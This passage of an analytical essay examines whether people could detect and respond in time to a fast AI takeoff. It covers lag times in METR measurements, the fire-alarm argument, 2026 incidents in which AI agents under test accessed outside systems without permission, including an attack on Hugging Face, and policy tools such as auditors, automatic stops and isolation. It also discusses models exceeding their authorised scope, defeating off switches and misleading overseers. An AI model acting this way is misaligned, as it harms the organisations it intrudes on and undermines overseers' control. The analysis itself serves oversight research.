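A controlled experiment would avoid this problem, but such experiments are getting harder to run. METR (2026) asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. A growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, so the experiment would underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran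 several AI agents at once.

**Companies that rate themselves.** In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff and counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone. It also objected that the argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before AI did all the research.

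Outside assessors are less likely to make mistakes that suit the company, but they depend on it for access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its autumn assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details would have helped other companies go faster too. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

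Companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so the public can't see the latest models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. That reading fails once the internal models are included. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in its documentation for a recent model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

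### How soon a reader could notice a doubling

The table assumes that the pace of progress doubles within one quarter and then stays at the new level. It starts from the end of that quarter. It also assumes that the best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 15 points a year, and that the time horizon was 40 hours and had been doubling every 3.6 months.

| Months since the change | Rise in the index at the old pace | Rise at the new pace | Time horizon at the old pace | Time horizon at the new pace |
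|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 points | 7.5 points | 71 hours | 127 hours |
| 6 | 7.5 points | 15 points | 127 hours | 403 hours |
| 9 | 11.25 points | 22.5 points | 226 hours | 1,280 hours |

After three months, the index would be less than 4 points above the old trend. That gap is too small to be sure of, since Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4. One good model released slightly early could also produce it. After six months the gap would be 7.5 points, and if several models were above the old trend, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up.

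The time horizon would separate the two cases sooner, but only if METR had enough suitable tasks. After six months at the new pace, METR would need tasks that take people about ten work weeks, and few people would be willing to spend that long on a task just to show how long it takes.

Unreleased models would add to the delay. Anthropic finished training an internal model in July 2026 and still had not released it when METR published its assessment in November. If this added about three months, an outsider would recognise the doubling about nine months after it happened. The actual delay was longer, because METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025 and the public learned of its estimate 13 months later.

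In those nine months, AI would have made a year and a half of progress at the old pace. If the pace had instead doubled again every quarter, AI would have made three and a half years of progress and would be moving eight times as fast as before. Both cases look the same in the first quarter, so a reader would need later measurements to tell them apart. Given Ord's result about finite data, the reader still could not tell from those measurements whether growth would keep accelerating.

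The reader still wouldn't know the cause. To attribute it to AI, somebody would have to rule out that the company had sped up its chip purchases, hired many more researchers or found one unusually good method, as in 2024. Most of that information is inside the company, and even with special access, METR needed eleven weeks to reach an uncertain answer.

Measurements this slow could detect the approach to a takeoff, but not a takeoff that lasts only days. A year's progress in a week would require 52 times the old pace, whereas METR estimates about twice the old pace. The index would show a gradual rise to that level in time, but if the pace rose that far within a week, the whole takeoff would fall between two readings. The company's own researchers would be the most likely to notice, because they can test a model during training, before its release.

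## Judging whether a warning would be acted on in time

A warning protects people only if somebody acts on it before the takeoff is over. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people could see signs of AGI and still do nothing, because each of them would be waiting for the others. The events of 2026 are a good test of his argument, and they also provide some figures for how long companies and governments take to respond to an unwelcome discovery about AI.

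### What a fire alarm is for

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, more than because it tells people there is a fire. He relies on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In other versions, 75% of students who were alone responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

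When smoke comes from under a door, nobody in the room wants to look panicky. Everyone stays calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm people. A fire alarm gets people to act because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Yudkowsky points out that it does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke.

He expects signs that AGI is coming, but no clear alarm, because people can always argue about what a sign means. For example, when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for computers than many had thought.

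*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A fire alarm would be a milestone that people had widely agreed to treat as a sign that AGI was close. People have suggested chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these, but people never widely agreed on any of them, and few took them as a sign that AGI was imminent.

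### Experts who missed what was coming

Yudkowsky cites wrong predictions by the people best placed to know. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one in the Chicago pile.

In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". At the time, physicists could split atoms only by laboriously bombarding them with particles. Yudkowsky thinks experts like Rutherford estimate how long something would take with the tools they have now, and forget that the tools will improve.

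The physicist Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's remarks in a newspaper and soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He did this without any alarm to prompt him, and after the leading authority in his field had publicly discouraged such work. His case shows that one well-informed person can act early without anyone's permission. But he had plenty of time, since chemists did not discover the fission of uranium until the end of 1938.

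Yudkowsky also concludes from these cases that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know. While the pile was running in Chicago, most physicists outside the project could still have believed that such a pile was fifty years off. In AI today, the best-informed people work for a few companies, so a warning depends heavily on what they are willing to tell others.

### Objections to the essay

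Yudkowsky chose cases in which experts were badly wrong. These cases show that experts can miss an invention two or three years away, but not how often this happens. He accepts that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away, but he claims that both situations feel the same to the forecaster.

One reader compared this with rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster could therefore be surprised without having made a mistake, which is a reason to prepare early.

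Another reader thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to the absence of evidence. If nobody outside a laboratory has seen any trace of a powerful AI, that is at least weak evidence that the laboratory doesn't have one.

Readers also questioned Yudkowsky's use of a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others were asked about every task and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the difference as a sign that the researchers were giving answers that sounded respectable. One reader pointed out that those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of particular jobs, so they may have chosen a late date for full automation to be consistent with those estimates. The difference still shows that neither number is reliable.

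The most useful objection is that people leave when they hear a fire alarm because they have practised since childhood. If so, a government or company could choose a milestone, even a rather arbitrary one, and train people to respond to it. People would need to agree on what to do when AI reached the milestone, but not on what the milestone meant.

### How well the essay fits 2026

Yudkowsky thought that shortly before the end, signs might become so obvious that people would feel able to say AGI was 10 or 15 years away. By late 2026, leading figures were making much stronger claims. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In November, Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said that superintelligence "is arriving", and Hinton said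 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Embarrassment was therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least within the industry. But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep arguing about the signs. Wang was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, but nobody had verified the proof. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world might need a way to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

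The comparison with a fire also leaves out the disadvantage of responding alone. Someone who leaves a burning building is safer even if nobody follows, but a company that slows down by itself loses ground to its competitors and may not make anyone safer if they carry on. This problem would remain even if everyone heard the alarm. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree.

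### How long people took to respond

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. The best-known was an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and Hugging Face had already made it public.

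Others waited much longer to hear about incidents that concerned them. The Australian government learned on 10 September that agents had accessed one of its portals on 18 June, 84 days earlier. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Companies did act on what they found. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August, 29 days after OpenAI traced the attack, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI reacted faster to another incident in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on about 20 September, the same date the Press Trust of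 India gives for the incident. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies' own staff also applied pressure by signing a letter that asked the industry to pace itself. Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car unless somebody can turn it off.

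In his September essay, Amodei called for evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He worried that a group of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law and listed what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. A few hours after Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans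 a superintelligence could become.

The US government did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. CBS News reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His government did agree with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

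Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build such AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be safe. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would still object if every country took part.

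The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's role in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't think the AI industry should police itself. Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, which is one reason he wants a law. Until there is one, Anthropic and OpenAI can drop their voluntary limits at any time.

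Companies responded to the warnings of 2026 by stopping some of their own work for days or weeks, while governments mostly talked. Nothing that happened that year was a hard takeoff, and a more frightening event might make people act faster. But an AI trying to hide would probably be harder to trace than the agents of July.

### Comparing the delays with a takeoff

The table shows what would happen during delays as long as those of 2026. It assumes that the takeoff consists of ten equally long doublings and that the event that should cause a response happens at the start.

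| Length of the takeoff | Capability after 7 days (the Hugging Face delay) | Capability after 84 days (the Australian delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | About 1,000 times the starting level since the first day | The same |
| 4 weeks | Almost 6 times the starting level | About 1,000 times, reached eight weeks earlier |
| 10 months | 1.2 times the starting level | Almost 7 times the starting level |

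In a takeoff of ten months, a company that needed a week to understand an incident would lose little time. A government that heard about it after 84 days would still have more than half a year, although it would face a far more capable AI than the one in the incident. In a takeoff of four weeks, the company could still act, but the government would hear too late. A takeoff of ten hours would be over before the company understood the incident or the government heard about it.

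These delays measure only the time taken to recognise or report an incident, and a new law takes longer. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. New York passed its RAISE Act, which regulates leading AI developers, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three takeoffs in the table would fit between those dates.

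### Reporting duties

Because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They also recommend emergency plans and war games, which would give officials practice, as fire drills do.

One of their proposals is to require companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. Companies would report measures of automation and progress, how they supervise the AI systems they use internally, and any incidents. They would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Economists need this breakdown to estimate r better. Chan and colleagues find that existing laws either don't cover companies' internal use of AI properly or don't specify what to report. Amodei proposes that companies assess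 the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.

Reports would be most useful in a takeoff of many months or years. If companies reported every quarter, a takeoff of four weeks could start and finish between two reports. A duty to report serious incidents within a day could help in a takeoff of weeks, if the recipient had the power to act. Such a duty would have spared the Australian government most of its 84-day wait in 2026 if the company had noticed the access promptly.

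Reporting is less burdensome than the other measures, but companies can comply with a rule and still defeat its purpose. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually uses.

### Auditors inside the companies

Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside experts could evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently. US nuclear power stations have resident government inspectors, and Amodei gives the example of officials who work inside banks. He wants auditors to have about the same access as employees.

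Auditors on site could see a warning sign the day it appeared, so they might still be useful in a takeoff that lasted a few weeks, but they would need authority to stop the work or a direct line to someone who had it. Explaining what they saw would take them longer, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. A takeoff that lasted only hours could easily happen overnight, when no auditor was working.

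In a pilot review with such access, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

The main drawback of audits for companies is the risk to their secrets. Mowshowitz reports that companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that audits will have no consequences. Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block a model that fails its tests, which would make audits matter more but also give officials considerable power over companies.

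### Limits on speed

Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. This would work even if nobody recognised a warning, but somebody would have to measure capability quickly and accurately. Public indexes can take months to show even a doubled pace of progress, so a regulator could hardly use them to enforce a quarterly limit. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak thinks keeping control of AI would require a cap on the rate of progress, but Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

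A waiting period is easier to check. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay may grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

A rule that each new model must wait before helping to build the next would set a minimum time between models. Ten rounds of improvement would include nine waits, which alone would take 18 weeks if each lasted 14 days, or about 18 to 27 months if each lasted 60 to 90 days. Both are too long for a hard takeoff. If everyone obeyed such a rule, it would prevent a takeoff within hours that needed many new models, however good the AI was at research.

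The rule would do little against a single jump during one training run. Its effect would also depend on how it defines a new model. The shortest rounds of improvement, which change only the surrounding software or use brief post-training, might not count as new models. A definition broad enough to include them would close this gap, but companies would then have to wait after thousands of harmless changes.

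Waiting also delays useful products and medical research, and a company that waits alone helps its competitors. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly written law could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured.

Countries would also have to trust each other to keep to the same limits, so Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify that they do. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Countries would therefore have to agree before any takeoff began. Without an agreement, a country might threaten or attack a rival it thought was about to gain a decisive lead.

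### Ways to stop the work

Chan and colleagues want governments, data centre operators and AI companies to prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company can do this within about a day if it wants to, so people could use such a procedure in a takeoff of weeks. In a takeoff of hours, people wouldn't have time to decide, so a computer would have to stop the work automatically when some measurement crossed a limit. The AI would also have to be unable to interfere with the measurement or the off switch.

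Automatic stops would sometimes halt work unnecessarily. A monitor that checks a data centre every hour and wrongly stops work in one check out of a thousand would cause almost nine false stops a year, and the company might be tempted to raise the threshold for stopping or turn the monitor off. Anyone who gained control of the stop mechanism could also use it to halt a competitor's work, or demand something in return for not using it.

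Isolating an AI from outside networks requires no decision during the takeoff. Chan and colleagues propose that companies run some tests and uses of automated research on networks with no outside connection. OpenAI barred internet access before it resumed training in October, and Anthropic trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters. Isolation could help however fast the takeoff was, especially against an AI that tried to take over spare computers. But it slows ordinary work, and an isolated AI could still improve itself on the chips it already had.

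## Judging whether understanding AGI first would be a defence

Isolation and automatic stops protect people by restraining an AI. People who understood AGI well enough before building it might be able to build one that stayed safe however fast it improved. But "understanding AGI" can mean at least three things, and each would prevent a different kind of disaster.

- **Predicting when improvement would run away.** Developers who knew this could stop before that point or have controls ready when they reached it. This would prevent an accidental takeoff, but it wouldn't tell them what the AI would do afterwards.
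- **Knowing which goals a system will keep as it changes.** An AI that improves itself keeps replacing parts of itself, so its tenth version might not want what the first one wanted. If developers knew that good goals would survive every change, even a takeoff within hours might do no harm.
- **Reading what a particular system is doing.** This would expose an AI that was hiding its abilities or planning to escape. But reading takes time, and an AI that went through ten versions in ten hours would leave people an hour to examine each.

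People can have one of these abilities without the others. Fermi could predict when a nuclear pile would become critical without knowing what any particular neutron would do. A developer might likewise be able to read a model's plans but not know what goals its successor would have.

### The case for theory before building

The Singularity Institute for AI, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, concentrated on an AI's goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something engineers have to design, and described the features he thought would produce it. He also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's.

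Goertzel could not find the institute's full argument written down anywhere, so he reconstructed it in his 2010 essay, which is on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
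3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI was "provably" friendly from the start, a hard takeoff would probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist.

If all four premises are true, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without such a proof will probably cause human extinction. Goertzel called this the "Scary Idea". He agreed that the reasoning made sense given the premises, but found only premise 1 reasonably plausible. He thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms.

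He also thought premise 1 was irrelevant. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had told his students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody planned to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and bring it up among people. By his account, she then argued that the risk was at least not zero, and that people should be very careful when so much was at stake.

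Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, conceded that its staff commonly held the Scary Idea but that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. This was a serious weakness in a claim that other people's work would probably kill everyone. The idea could still be true, and even a small risk of extinction would justify a lot of caution. But that caution could take many forms, and a small risk alone doesn't show that a proof has to come first.

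### Whether goals would last

Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about what self-improvement would do to an AI's goals. Muehlhauser imagined an extremely capable machine whose only goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought the machine was unlikely to change this goal, and cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The basic reason is that the machine would judge any change by its present goal, and a future version with a different goal would make fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

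Goertzel doubted that such a machine was possible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected any real AI to depend partly on processes it doesn't consciously direct. Its goals might then drift as it interacted with the world, and he suspected they would drift away from stupid goals. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that the institute had none for its view either.

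If Muehlhauser is right, a mistake in the first version's goals could become permanent. If Goertzel is right about drift, even well-chosen goals might not last, and he gave no strong reason to think they would change for the better. Both views are reasons to find out, before a takeoff begins, how goals change.

Developers might also avoid the problem by building an AI that does not rewrite itself. Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than people, that would watch over humanity and prevent dangerous uses of technology. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that the Nanny's builders would probably have to make its goals survive radical self-modification, but Goertzel replied that it wouldn't need to modify itself radically. Avoiding radical changes would make its goals easier to preserve, but the Nanny would have to stop every other project from building an AI that did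 rewrite itself.

### The case for building first

Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AGI was a very important problem, but he doubted that theory alone could solve it. He gave three reasons to think that nobody could prove an AGI safe:

- **A proof is about mathematics, and a computer is a physical object.** The proof would depend on current physics, which scientists might later revise.
- **Nobody can say exactly what to prove.** People understand "safe" and "friendly" mostly through intuition and experience, and don't know how to turn them into a precise goal.
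- **Practical intelligence is probably unpredictable.** Goertzel strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals while modifying itself, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, looked for ways to make a friendly AGI significantly more likely, though not guaranteed. Later work hasn't removed the difficulty of proving AGI safe. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) proposes a way forward, but begins by saying that methods for doing so were still lacking.

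Goertzel's plan was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Researchers would use the results to develop a solid theory. Humanity would then decide together whether to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause, or build a Nanny.

This plan is safe only if the early AGIs can't start a hard takeoff. Goertzel thought they almost certainly couldn't until one had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human. The institute thought the experiments themselves might cause the disaster. The evidence favours Goertzel's view for today's systems, because developers have studied many of them without a takeoff and the feedback still seems too weak to sustain itself. His argument gets weaker as AI approaches human level. Studying systems that are too weak to deceive anyone may also teach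 researchers little about systems that can.

Developers have followed the first part of his plan by building early systems and experimenting on them. They do not yet have a solid theory, and a few companies are deciding what to build next. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that present methods make the problem worse. Engineers understand the training process, but they grow an AI instead of designing it, and nobody understands the resulting system. A language model has no line of code where a designer could write its goals, so even a correct theory of goals might be hard to apply to one.

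### What Fermi knew in advance

Days before his team finished Chicago Pile-1, Fermi predicted "almost to the exact brick" when it would become self-sustaining, according to *Computations Forecast Success*, an account on the Atomic Archive website. He relied on measurements of the partly built pile, not on theory alone, and the first estimates had been wrong.

The physicists had tested each arrangement of uranium and graphite separately and calculated what k would be in an infinitely large pile. They got 1.07 for uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for uranium oxide with two grades of graphite. Smyth reports that the real pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, which indicated that the calculated values of k were too low. This error was dangerous because a team that relied on the estimates and took no measurements could have kept adding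 layers long after the pile could run. If the pile had been large enough and had no absorbers, k could have passed the level at which delayed neutrons keep the reaction slow.

Fermi's team avoided this by measuring the pile as it grew. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and every morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The radioactivity is hard to extrapolate because it rises steeply as k approaches 1, so the team divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the radioactivity. This number falls to zero at the critical point, and it made a straight line when plotted against the number of layers. If it had been 60 at the 36th layer and 30 at the 46th, for example, they could have expected it to reach zero at the 56th.

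Accounts differ on the exact layer. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that the team had expected the pile to be critical at the 51st layer, but in most accounts it was finished at the 57th.

The team also had controls well before the critical layer. They kept cadmium strips in the pile and carefully took them out once a day to see how close it was to going critical. Two safety rods were ready, and electric motors would automatically push in another rod if the reaction became too strong. On the evening of 1 December, Anderson and his colleague Walter Zinn were certain that the pile would run if they pulled out the rods. They locked the rods in place and waited for Fermi, as they had agreed.

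Even so, there was some risk. The pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system, according to the US Department of Energy's history. Fermi had persuaded his superior, Arthur Compton, that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction, but the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians still called the experiment a "gamble" in a densely populated city.

Fermi's method was closer to Goertzel's plan than to a proof on paper. His team used theory to decide what to measure, and found errors in their numbers by taking measurements as the pile grew. They could do this because a pile below the threshold was harmless and obeyed the same physics as one above it.

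AI developers could try something similar with Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough figures put the feedback at about 60% of the threshold. Developers could recalculate it for every new model and estimate when it would reach the threshold. But the estimate depends partly on engineers' guesses about their own productivity, which are much less reliable than a foil measurement. A new algorithm could also push the feedback past the threshold in a single step.

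### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons (equal to 15 million tons of TNT). Its designers had expected 6 to 7 megatons according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and 5 to 6 according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives a prediction of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. If that range is right, the designers also badly underestimated their uncertainty, because the yield was almost twice their maximum.

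Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Once the bomb had gone off, nobody could make the explosion smaller.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they supposedly assumed that lithium-7, the more common form in nature, would contribute little. But fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium, a fuel for nuclear fusion. Physicists knew little about this reaction at the time, and their figure for how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

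But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and their laboratory's modern calculations show that lithium-7 added little to the explosion. At their request, colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, checked this with Livermore's own software and got similar results. The paper reports only the outcome of these calculations, so outsiders can't easily check them. Still, agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than a story repeated for decades.

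Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the cause. For instance, the designers may have been wrong about how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. Few documents explain how anybody resolved the discrepancy at the time, and the cause may never be fully clear.

The designers of Castle Bravo were leading experts on the physics of hydrogen bombs, but their precise prediction was wrong by a factor of more than two. Other experts then accepted a plausible explanation, which also appears in internal Los Alamos documents. AI developers could make the same mistake if a model behaved unexpectedly, fixing a likely cause and leaving the real fault in place. Weapons designers can correct their calculations before the next test, but AI developers might not get another chance after a hard takeoff that went badly.

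### What people knew before Chernobyl

Some engineers had identified a dangerous fault years before the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test at low power. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, describes two main design defects.

The first defect was that steam could strengthen the reaction. Water cooled the reactor and absorbed some of the neutrons, but it absorbed fewer as more of it turned to steam. The stronger reaction could then produce even more steam. Calculations after the accident showed that in normal long-term use, losing all the water would have raised k by four to five times as much as it takes to make a reactor prompt critical. The design documents had stated that steam would have the opposite effect.

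The other defect was in the rods that were supposed to stop the reaction. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there became stronger for a moment. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully. An operator who pressed the emergency button could therefore strengthen the reaction before the rods suppressed it.

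Engineers discovered the problem with the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, a power station in Lithuania with the same type of reactor. The chief designer informed the other stations and said he would change the design, but he didn't, and the stations didn't adopt the precautions he recommended. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur, but nearly all of them occurred together at Chernobyl.

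The operators did not know how dangerous the reactor had become. They knew they were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in it, but they thought this was only for balancing power across the reactor. They didn't know that the effect of steam became more dangerous as they took rods out. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated the equivalent number of rods in the reactor, and each calculation took 10 to 15 minutes.

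In 1986, the safety advisers relied on Soviet experts who put almost all the blame on the operators. By 1992, the advisers put more of the blame on the design and the organisations responsible for it. They still criticised the operators for changing the test without approval and starting it at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. They also said nobody knows for certain what started the final power surge, although the falling rods were probably a decisive factor.

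After the accident, Soviet engineers used this knowledge to modify the reactors so that safety no longer relied on every operator knowing the physics. They added permanent neutron absorbers, changed the fuel to weaken the effect of steam, made the emergency rods faster and displayed the rod count in the control room. Operators also needed two keys to switch off the emergency protection.

### How well people understand AI in 2026

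Researchers can already explain small parts of what a language model does. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, breaks lines in text of a fixed width. They found that, although nobody had programmed it to, the model keeps an internal count of the characters in the current line and compares it with the width to determine whether the next word will fit.

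The work shows that people can find a real mechanism inside a system they did not design. But it explains only one skill, which researchers can easily check by counting the characters themselves. They would have much more trouble confirming that they had found a wish to avoid being switched off.

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought. This is much easier than studying its weights, but useful only if the text reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. If this continues, developers will become less able to monitor AI systems as those systems become more dangerous.

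Developers know even less about which goals their systems will keep. OpenAI found by testing GPT-6.1 Astra that the model strayed outside its authorised scope. A company that could predict a model's goals from its training would have known this before testing.

AI could help with the research itself. Chan and colleagues report that AI beat human experts on a problem in alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. This suggests that progress in understanding AI could speed up as AI becomes more capable. In a takeoff, an AI might do years of safety research in a day.

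It would be hard to know whether to believe the research. People have no automatic test for whether an AI will keep its goals after ten rounds of self-improvement, and models are still poor at designing tests themselves. If an AI did ten years of research in a day and people needed a month to check each year's worth, checking it all would take ten months. If the takeoff happened within hours, people would have to trust the research before reading it, and an AI with bad goals could have written it to mislead them.

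### Whether understanding would bring AGI sooner

Learning how AGI works could also help people build it. The measurements that showed Fermi when his pile would become dangerous also showed the US government that it would work. Before the pile ever ran, the army's Manhattan District was negotiating with the chemical company du Pont to build a plant based on it. The result was the $350 million Hanford works, which produced plutonium for bombs.

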